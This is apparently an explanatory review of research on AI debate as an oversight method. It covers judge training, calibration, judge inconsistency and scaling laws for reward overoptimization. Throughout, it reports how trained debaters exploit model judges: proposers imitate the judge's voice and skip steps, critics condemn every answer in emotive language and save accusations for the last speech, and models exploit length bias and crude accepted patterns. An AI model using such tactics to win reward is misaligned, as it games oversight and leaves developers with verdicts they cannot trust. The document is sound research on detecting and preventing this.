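Most of the advantage over a single consultant comes from hearing a case for both answers. The debaters' replies to each other seem to add little. When the team trained models for debates of one speech each, which allow no replies, the judge was as accurate as in the longer debates. This does not fit well with the original theory, in which debate works because an opponent exposes false claims.

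The opponent seemed to influence what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model. The trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that figure is very noisy, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen's team also had an untuned GPT-4o judge both sets of speeches. Across the stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98. The consultants' correlated at only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuaded one particular judge.

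The high correlation does not prove that the debaters had learned honest persuasion, since two OpenAI models may well share the same weaknesses. The rise in accuracy is better evidence, but it is modest, and the judge was in most respects a stronger model than the debaters and lacked only access to the story. Arnesen's team points out that a future judge may instead be unable to follow the reasoning, which this experiment did not test.

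### A judge trained on known answers

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained the judge and the debaters at the same time. The task was again reading comprehension with a hidden story and two possible answers, and all the models were versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the judge was instructed to trust only these.

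After each debate, the winning argument received a reward equal to the positive difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, and the losing argument received the negative of that difference. The judge also trained on some of the debates to predict the correct answer from the question and the arguments. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions was 73.1% at the start, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50.

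Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge, which saw the questions and answers but no arguments. Its accuracy stayed at about 67%, while the lead of the judge that saw the arguments grew from about 6 points to 11. That judge therefore improved by learning something about reading arguments, rather than by learning which kind of answer tends to be correct. Unlike Arnesen's team, Radhakrishnan found no clear sign that stronger debaters made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

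A judge trained on known answers is useful only if its skill carries over to tasks where nobody has the answers, because a developer who has the answers could train the debaters on them directly.

Radhakrishnan proposed to test this in two stages. A developer would first train the judge and the debaters on tasks with known answers. The developer would then freeze the judge, train the debaters on a new kind of task, and use answers withheld from training to check whether the judge's verdicts become reliable there too. The 2023 experiment did not test a new kind of task, since its held-out questions came from the same collection as its training questions. Human verdicts avoid the objection in principle, because people can judge a debate whose correct answer nobody knows. But the people whose verdicts tuned Arnesen's judge had also judged debates over questions with known answers, in their case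 about stories.

### Human and model judges compared

A judge tuned on human verdicts is useful only if those verdicts are good. Khan and colleagues had both people and prompted models judge debates about stories the judges could not read. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest model judge. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations. They did not use the correct answers to choose them, because a developer with a real oversight problem would not have those answers. The study collected 6,476 human verdicts in more than a thousand hours, or over nine minutes each.

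| Judge sees | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People did better than the model judge throughout, and the gap was widest in consultancy. Arnesen's team notes that the model judge in this study agreed with its most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agreed would score 50%, because each consultant is wrong half the time, so 54% is about what we would expect from a judge that agrees this often. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole story, so the questions were within its ability.

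After debates, human judges were better calibrated than after consultancy, and they tended to be underconfident. When Khan's team kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of these. A developer could train a model judge on such confidence ratings instead of only yes-or-no verdicts, as Arnesen's team did.

The newer comparison by Carro and colleagues also favours people, but less clearly. Debate made people more accurate, while its effect on model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop could be due to chance. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less room to improve than people who started below 50%.

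The team tried to remove that head start by instructing half of the model judges to hold false beliefs about the topic. In this setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 51%. Claude judges with false beliefs moved further towards the false answer, from 13% correct before the debate to 8% after it.

Combining several verdicts helped people more than models. When the researchers pooled human verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the same method gave 53% before and 55% after, a difference too small to treat as an improvement. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them removes few errors.

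Human judges were right 88% of the time in Khan's study and 58% in Carro's. The studies differed in their people, questions and debaters, but the gap shows how much the value of a tuned judge depends on whose verdicts it learns to predict. A model that perfectly imitated Carro's participants would be a poor judge because it would repeat their mistakes.

### Why calibration may not last

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that a judge calibrated on one task can be badly miscalibrated on another. They asked thirteen models to state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task including maths, code and summaries. For each judge they fitted a correction on one task and tested it on another, using rules such as answer matching and unit tests in place of human verdicts.

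The main set of 448 transfers used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds and adds a constant. Applying the correction to a new task made the probabilities worse than no correction in 34% of cases, probably in large part because the constant reflects how many answers were right on the first task. Temperature scaling, which has no constant, made them worse in only 13% of cases. The best method was to fit a new temperature on 16 labelled examples from the new task, which made them worse in 9%.

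Sixteen labels can be enough to improve a correction, but not to establish that an old one has failed. Afrin and Shihab devised a statistical test for such failures, and even with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of them. They also show that nobody can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. Comparing how often answers are correct on the old and new tasks does not help either. In their example, a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These numbers are exactly right on the old task but reversed on the new one, where the answers rated at 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of all answers are correct on each task, so the comparison cannot detect the change.

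Debate training can cause the same kind of shift even when the task does not change. The 2018 digit classifier was trained on randomly chosen pixels, but the debaters picked pixels to convince it, so its confidence on random pixels was a poor guide to its confidence during the game. The tuned judge in Arnesen's experiment was trained on arguments from people and GPT-4-class models. When first tested on consultants built on Llama 3 8B, it sided with them only 36% of the time, although they were right half the time. The researchers suspect that these consultants were either weaker than those in its training data or different from them.

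A judge can agree well with a fixed test set and still show such problems once training begins. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that give the score directly. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed with the large model about equally well on 738 test examples. The researchers then used the judges to train other models. As models trained with the direct scorers earned higher rewards from their judge, their scores from the large model fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both, though partly by giving answers that both overrated. These models wrote single answers, so the experiment does not show how well either kind of judge would score models that face an opponent.

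### Judges that contradict themselves

A judge's verdict also depends on the format in which it is asked to judge. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it rates an answer from 1 to 5 than when it labels the answer true or false. According to Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), judges also contradict themselves when they score answers one at a time and then compare them in pairs. Their system, FairJudge, trains the judge to be consistent across these formats. In debate training, a judge that compares two proposals may therefore need recalibrating before it can rule on a single proposal and its critique.

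The number of rules a judge is given at once matters too. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each model judged the conversations twice, once with one rule at a time and once with all 57 together. An answer that breaks any one rule also breaks the set, so the two methods should agree.

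Checking a conversation against each rule separately often gave a different result from checking it against all the rules at once. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it considered that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. With two rules, the methods disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of conversations, and with 57 rules, they disagreed on 40 to 80%.

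Some of this growth is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its single-rule checks, and those errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. But this doesn't explain all of the growth. Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts rule by rule, and for 65 to 79% of the rules, a judge's verdicts differed significantly between the two methods. The judge was nearly always more lenient when it saw the whole set. The judges combined their own verdicts correctly within a single response, but they had read the individual rules differently.

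A judge of debates may have to apply several instructions at once, such as to rule on whether the answer is correct, ignore unverified quotations and disregard tone. Human verdicts on one instruction would then be weak evidence of how the judge applies it alongside the others. Telling the judge to go through the instructions one by one does not reliably help, since Liao's team found that it made three models more consistent and two less so.

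Rewriting the rules worked better. An automated procedure added explicit priorities and exceptions, and the two best versions made 18% and 21% of the conversations consistent while making 4% inconsistent. Training the judge had a larger effect. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched its earlier verdicts on the separate rules, and its inconsistency rate fell from 71% to 38%. They note that they could just as well have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set. A developer would need to know which verdicts people agree with to choose between the two, but the study measures only whether the judge's verdicts are consistent with each other.

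## How do debaters learn to exploit a frozen model judge?

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses through ordinary training, without knowing anything about the judge or intending to mislead it. This happens in four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem. They differ by chance, so one may skip a difficult step and another may state a guess with great confidence.
2. The judge makes a mistake and gives a bad attempt a high score.
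3. The training algorithm makes everything in that attempt more probable, including the feature that fooled the judge.
4. At the next training step the model produces that feature more often, so the judge rewards it more often.

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistake, so the cycle repeats until the feature appears in most debates. By then the judge is scoring debates unlike any that people judged when the developer tuned it, and it may make new mistakes that start the cycle again. Random errors don't spread this way, because debaters cannot cause them.

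Selecting the answers that a judge scores highest can reduce accuracy, even if nobody changes the proposer's weights. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of ten programming problems and had a weaker open model score them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best-scoring of n attempts. As n rose from 1 to 20, the proposer won more often but was correct less often. The judge therefore already overrated some of the incorrect solutions that Sonnet ordinarily writes. On abstract puzzles, however, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

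### Which mistakes spread

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) try to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product exposure. Suppose a training step contains 256 attempts, 1% of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts 75% of those. The model is then rewarded for the pattern an average of 1.92 times per step, the lowest rate at which any pattern caught on in their main runs.

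The team trained a small model on maths problems against seven judges. The patterns used to exploit the judges were crude, such as a lone bracket, a string of gibberish or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. The judges could compare each answer with the right one, yet one of them accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to catch on was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The winning pattern had usually been rewarded several hundred times by the time it caught on, so a pattern that is rewarded twice as often catches on in about half the time.

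Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on a fixed test (97.9% against 93.3%) was easier to exploit, because it accepted two of the crude patterns far more often. On hard problems, the model exploited it in all three runs and the other judge in one.

All the exploitation happened on problems the model could rarely solve. If the judge accepts one of eight attempts at a problem, that attempt scores 0.875 above the group's average, but if it accepts seven, each accepted attempt scores only 0.125 above. A trick that works where honest attempts fail can therefore get up to seven times as much reinforcement as one that works on an easy problem. This is awkward because developers want debate mainly for hard problems.

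Lyu's team had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the model on them first. Without planting, the model produced one in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A flaw that the model almost never finds by chance may do no harm in a short run.

Other exploits need no planting because they look like ordinary answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems against frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. With one judge, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The same model gained about five points when Wang trained it on known answers. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions, including one in which every step was right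 except the final addition.

Wang also found that such a run can look more successful than it is. In the same setting, the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose from 51% to 74%, mostly because the model more consistently gave the answer that was already its most likely one. The accuracy of the model's most likely answer to each problem barely changed.

### The rise and fall of true quality

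The standard measurement of this process predates debate training with modern language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the reward models that developers use to predict human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained a language model to score highly with a proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of its responses.

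The proxy's score went on rising throughout training, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fits the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The variable d measures how far training has moved the model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes its own responses than the starting model did.

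With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain in true quality is 1 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 near d = 2.7, and falls back to zero near d = 7.4. The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. Picking the best of n responses without training produced the same rise and fall, with d replacing log d in the formula.

Gao and colleagues argue that α is smaller than it would be with a perfect proxy because part of any proxy's score is noise, and training partly optimizes for that noise. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. When debaters learn from a frozen judge's verdicts, their arguments shift away from its training data in the same way.

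By the same formula, if the developer collects new labels and retrains the proxy so that training covers the distance d in k equal stages, true quality improves by βd log k more than it would with a frozen proxy. In the example, four stages instead of one would raise the improvement at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5. Gao's team derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining, and did not test it.

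Two limits of the experiment matter for debate. It treated the gold model as correct by definition, so the results leave out the mistakes of real human judges. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and the team warns that its curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality does not always rise at first, however. In Wang's runs, it stayed flat or fell almost from the start because the judge already accepted many wrong answers before training.

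*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of human comparisons, M, to the analysis. In its model, the improvement in true quality cannot exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)}), where σ is the spread of quality among the model's responses and K is the KL divergence. Early in training K is the smaller term, so increasing it helps. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2M), the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further training can only fit the proxy's errors.

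Because the logarithm grows slowly, a hundred times as many human comparisons raises the maximum gain by less than a third, from 3.7σ with 512 comparisons to 4.8σ with 51,200. The proof assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about any others, so a judge that generalises well could beat the bound. But in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human and made up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm described the gains closely. They obtained the optimised responses by selection and reweighting instead of reinforcement learning.

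### A critic that condemned every answer

These experiments had no opponent. In a debate the critic can exploit the judge too, and Wells and colleagues saw critics learn to make the judge reject correct answers.

Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The team compared four training setups:

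| Setup | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Known answers | Nothing, because a program checks the answer |
| Consultancy | The proposal |
| Short debate | The proposal and a critique |
| Long debate | The proposal, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's closing statement |

The judge stayed frozen, and the researchers repeated everything with a copy of the debaters' own model as judge. The results they present come from a single random seed, with one run of each setup per judge.

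Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished between consultancy and training on known answers, as the team had expected. With the stronger judge, the four setups were hard to tell apart because that judge could recognise nearly every correct proposal from the start.

In the long debate with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, almost entirely because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

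The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. Its complaints were general, for instance that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the long debate, it also learned to agree with the proposal at first and denounce it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

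The team calls these results signs of life. It spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which favours debate in the comparison. It also had no run in which the critic stayed untrained, so it cannot tell how much the critic's learning helped or hurt. The evidence that the critic exploited the judge is stronger, because it appears in both the measurements and the transcripts, and with two judges.

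### How the proposer improved while the judge got worse

Training with a harsh judge can still improve the proposer, as long as the judge accepts correct proposals more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 30% of wrong ones at the start, but only 30% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones after the critic has learned to attack everything. If 80% of proposals are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 44%. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, falls from 0.60 to 0.28 but is still positive, so training still favours correct proposals.

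The training signal can also disappear. Suppose six of the eight proposals in a group are correct and the judge rejects both wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of correct proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one is 88%. If it accepts 5%, the chance is 26%, and in the other 74% of groups all eight proposals receive the same reward and the algorithm learns nothing from them. Judge accuracy in Wells's run was heading in this direction when training stopped.

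The choice of task may also explain some of the improvement. Kenton and colleagues note that the debaters could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells's team made the model artificially weak by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A model limited this way can improve by learning to finish its work within the limit, and even a crude judge can reward that because an unfinished solution is easy to reject. Some of the gain might also be the increase in consistency that Wang observed. A failing judge could do more damage on a task where the proposer has to learn something new.

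Wells and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's failure might be acceptable if only the proposal matters. This is close to the DeepMind team's view of the critic as a defence attorney, but there are three reasons against relying on it.

A developer has to check the proposer's answers to tell whether it is improving, but debate is meant for tasks where nobody can check them. On those tasks, the developer would see the judge reject almost every answer. The proposer might be getting worse, or it might be improving while the critic attacks everything. Mixing problems with known answers into training would help to distinguish the two cases, provided that the debaters behave the same way on both kinds of problem.

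Because the critic and proposer share one set of weights, each reward for a baseless attack also changes the proposer, which is the model that users get. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded often enough for circumventing its instructions may come to act as if the ends justify the means, and they hope that debate will prevent this. A critic rewarded for bluffing gets similar training, but neither experiment measured whether the habit carries over to the proposer.

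Finally, a judge that rejects nearly everything makes every problem resemble the hard ones in Lyu's experiment. When seven of eight proposals fail, the one that succeeds is reinforced as strongly as possible, whether it succeeded because it was correct or because it contained something that swayed the judge. The critic's exploitation of the judge could therefore speed up the proposer's.

### Rewarded only for rejection

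Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. One is that the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the proposal, whether or not the proposal is correct. If 80 of 100 proposals are correct, an honest critic can win at most 20 debates, and it has to find the error in each. A critic can win the other 80 only by misleading the judge. The problem gets worse as training improves the proposer, because the critic has fewer chances to win honestly.

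Instructions do not seem to remove this incentive. Kenton's team told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, and both groups learned the same adversarial nitpicking.

### Speaking last

The other feature is that the critic speaks last in both of Wells's debate formats, which gives it two advantages. It can adapt its attack to everything the proposer has written, while the proposer has to prepare for objections it has not seen. Nobody can answer the critic's final statement, so a false claim there reaches the judge unchallenged. The delayed attack depends on the second advantage, because the proposer could have rebutted the same accusation if it had come in the first critique.

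The speaking order is not necessarily harmful in itself. *Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates*, a paper in economic theory, compares a second speaker who adds information to what the first speaker disclosed with one who can only obscure it. When the debaters' interests are exactly opposed, the audience learns the whole truth in the first case and nothing in the second. The paper assumes that the debaters and audience are perfectly rational, whereas emotive wording can sway a language model. Still, the result suggests that a critic who speaks second is valuable if it points to a checkable error, and that the trouble in Wells's run came from rewarding the critic equally for obscuring a sound solution.

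Giving the proposer the last word may just shift the advantage from the critic to the proposer. When Kenton's team tried this with a deliberately weakened judge, accuracy improved, but the proposer's closing rebuttals filled up with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

### Penalties and simultaneous closing statements

Wells and colleagues propose a fix for each cause. One is to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. The other is to have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. They had not tested either fix when they published.

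A penalty for baseless attacks has to be large enough to deter them without also deterring sound critiques. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a baseless attack on a correct proposal wins 60% of the time, and the judge recognises it as baseless 20% of the time. If a win is worth 1 and conceding is worth 0, the attack scores 0.6 − 0.2c on average, where c is the penalty, so conceding is better when c is above 3. But the judge will sometimes penalise a sound critique as well. If that happens 10% of the time and sound critiques win 80% of the time, they score 0.8 − 0.1c on average, and with a penalty above 8 the critic does better to stay silent about real errors. The penalty in this example therefore has to lie between 3 and 8. If the judge cannot tell baseless critiques from sound ones, there may be no such range.

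A judge that gives in to harsh language about a solution may also give in to harsh language about a critique. The proposer would then have a reason to call every objection baseless, and the developer would have let both debaters exploit the same weakness. Kenton's team and Arcadia Alignment both published after Wells, but neither tried a penalty of this kind, so its effect in training is unknown.

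Researchers have tried simultaneous speeches, but their experiments don't answer the question. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters spoke simultaneously, but each defended an assigned answer, so neither had a critic's one-sided incentive. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure the effect of speaking order. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky's team tried simultaneous rebuttals in the proposer-critic format but did not train the debaters.

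In Elasky's version the judge still read the critic's text second. Simultaneous writing prevents the critic from adapting its closing statement to the proposer's, but the critic may still benefit from being read last. A developer could have the judge read each debate in both orders and average the verdicts, as Khan's team did. The critic could also still save its main accusation for the closing statement, so that the proposer would have to answer it before seeing it.

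American policy debate, a competitive school and university format, bars speakers from introducing new arguments in the closing speeches, and the side defending the proposition speaks both first and last. In debate training, however, the judge would have to detect and disregard new arguments, so enforcing the ban would depend on the same judge that the debaters are learning to exploit.

A protocol whose incentives are sound in theory may still fail when models learn to play it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on a protocol in which a "prover" breaks a claim into parts and an "estimator" states how probable each part is. Under the theory's assumptions, a dishonest prover loses to a well-calibrated estimator. In training, the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or ended up playing in ways that conveyed no information. The models had only about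 a billion parameters, which may have been too few to play the game well, although Guan and Hou argue that scale does not fully explain the failure.

Wells and colleagues do not know whether their repairs would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler exploits would replace each one they remove. The UK's AI Security Institute lists a similar question among its open research problems. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* raises the concern that developers who keep correcting the exploits they notice will leave behind the ones that are harder to catch. The critic in Wells's run was easy to catch because its behaviour was conspicuous. A critic that learned to raise a subtle, plausible but false objection to each proof would cause the same fall in judge accuracy, and a person reading the transcripts could easily mistake it for a good critic.

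## Does an opponent keep a model judge accurate during training?

The critics in Wells's run made their judge less accurate. The strongest evidence that an opponent can instead help keep a judge accurate comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained models with the same weak judge, with and without a critic. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when it also read the critic's objections. The method worked only after the researchers capped the length of the critiques. A critic with no length limit exploited the judge, and the proposer's answers got worse.

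### The comparison

The run without a critic is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge reads an answer and its verdict becomes the reward. The researchers expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, so they chose a judge weaker than the debaters. The debaters are in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

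The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The team trained on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half. Unlike the problems in Wells's run, they were hard enough that both the proposer and the critic still had a lot of room to improve.

In the simplest debate, the judge reads a proposal and one critique. A longer version lets the proposer answer the critique. The team also did one training run on known answers as a rough upper bound.

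One model plays both roles, so the training algorithm has to improve two kinds of speech at once. For each problem, it picks one speech at random, such as the critique. It generates everything before that speech once, samples several versions of the speech, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. It updates the weights only on those versions. So in the two-speech debate, about half of each batch trains the proposer and the other half the critic.

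### Eight votes per debate

The judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, and that reasoning varies between attempts, so the judge may accept a proposal once and reject it the next time. Averaging eight votes on each debate reduces this noise.

If the judge accepts a given proposal with probability p, the share of eight votes that accept it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/8). The error is largest when the judge is undecided, at about 0.18 for p = 0.5, and falls to about 0.11 at p = 0.9. With a single vote the errors would be 0.5 and 0.3. Halving the eight-vote error would take 32 votes, and even with eight, a run the size of Wells's would need about 410,000 verdicts.

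Averaging the judge's votes does not reduce its biases. An average of eight votes reflects a bias more precisely than a single vote does, which makes the bias easier for the training algorithm to exploit.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. The formula uses the numbers of correct answers accepted (TP, for true positives), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and correct answers rejected (FN):

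MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A made-up example with 100 proposals, 70 of them correct, shows how the coefficient responds when a proposer exploits the judge.

| | Early in training | After the proposer exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.95 |
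| Judge accuracy | 81% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Accuracy falls by only ten points, but the coefficient falls by almost three quarters. The coefficient also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so tracking this one number is enough to detect exploitation by either debater.

If J is Youden's J, a is the share of proposals that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts, then MCC = J × √(a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))). The coefficient can therefore fall even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.60 when 75% of proposals are correct and 0.39 when 95% are. This matters little for Kenton's experiment, because the same judge's coefficient changes by less than 0.03 as the share of correct proposals varies between 65% and 77%.

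### Training without an opponent

Without a critic, training raised held-out accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, above the 66.7% that the judge reached by itself, so even a weak judge can improve a stronger model for a while. After the peak, accuracy and the judge's MCC fell while the reward kept rising.

In its solutions, the proposer learned to write opinions as if it were the judge or a critic, although these runs had no critic. About 90% of solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also claimed great authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

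One of the printed examples concerns a secretary who types letters from a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order, at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either finished or still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 cases, and it assumed that letter 9 is always typed next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders rather than one, so the total is 704.

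About half of the proposer's text is imagined reactions to its own argument. The imaginary critic "can't find flaws", and the proposer adds "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge retraced the argument and approved it. Its written verdict puts letter 9 last in the typing order, whereas the proposer had put it first, and does not mention the difference.

The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. The judge was frozen, so this change came entirely from the proposals it read. The proposer had learned to write solutions that the judge checked less carefully.

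Such tricks also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model trained on known answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones, while the models trained with a judge showed a smaller gap. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model without an opponent raised its training reward faster, but the gap again grew less than it did with known answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of problem. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to exploit it on all of them.

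### Training with an opponent

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was also 2.1 points higher, closing 45% of the 4.7-point gap to training on known answers.

The researchers consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. A developer without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, because the reward keeps rising, and so might train past the 72.6% level without knowing it. Debate settled near its best level without anyone having to pick the right moment to stop.

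The size of the gain is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. They chose the best point in each run using the same held-out problems on which they report accuracy, which slightly inflates every figure. The four debate runs also differed, three in their word limits and one in its prompt. The ceiling comes from a single run. If its true value were 75.9%, the lower end of their interval, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap instead of 45%.

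A larger concern is that the judge may have stayed accurate partly because the proposer changed more slowly. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the proposer on only half of each batch. If slower change were the whole explanation, accuracy under debate should have peaked near 72.6% and declined later. It peaked higher, which counts against this explanation, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. A run without an opponent at the reduced rate would have settled the matter, but the paper reports none.

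The transcripts suggest the critic changed what the proposer learned. Late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not write in the judge's voice. The critic conceded often at first and rarely by the end. Some of its objections correctly pointed out steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. The judge continued to work through the solutions step by step.

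The win rate alone could not show whether the debaters were still improving, because it can stay the same when both sides improve together. So the researchers matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Critics kept improving for about the first 25% of training and proposers for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling, where each side keeps relearning answers to the other's old tactics. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

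Debate gave the better result but needed more training steps to reach its peak. Its two roles may also interfere with each other because they share one set of weights. Using separate models would avoid this interference but double the memory required.

### What the word limit prevented, and what it cost

All four debate runs limited the critic's visible text, in most cases to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt included the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit also applied to any rebuttal by the proposer, but not to the original solution or to private reasoning.

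In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that accuracy collapsed. This happened even though the judge's instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic's job was to find flaws even in correct solutions. The researchers conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them.

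This result agrees with Wells's, where the critics also had no tight limit. Kenton's limits seem to have reduced the exploitation without eliminating it. At 150 words, the critic grew more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. It did not hinder the critic in the printed debate about minimising an expression, who needed only about 70 words, but the judge then wrote several thousand words of its own algebra before it agreed. When a critique is short, the judge has to work out the missing steps itself, and a weaker judge may be unable to.

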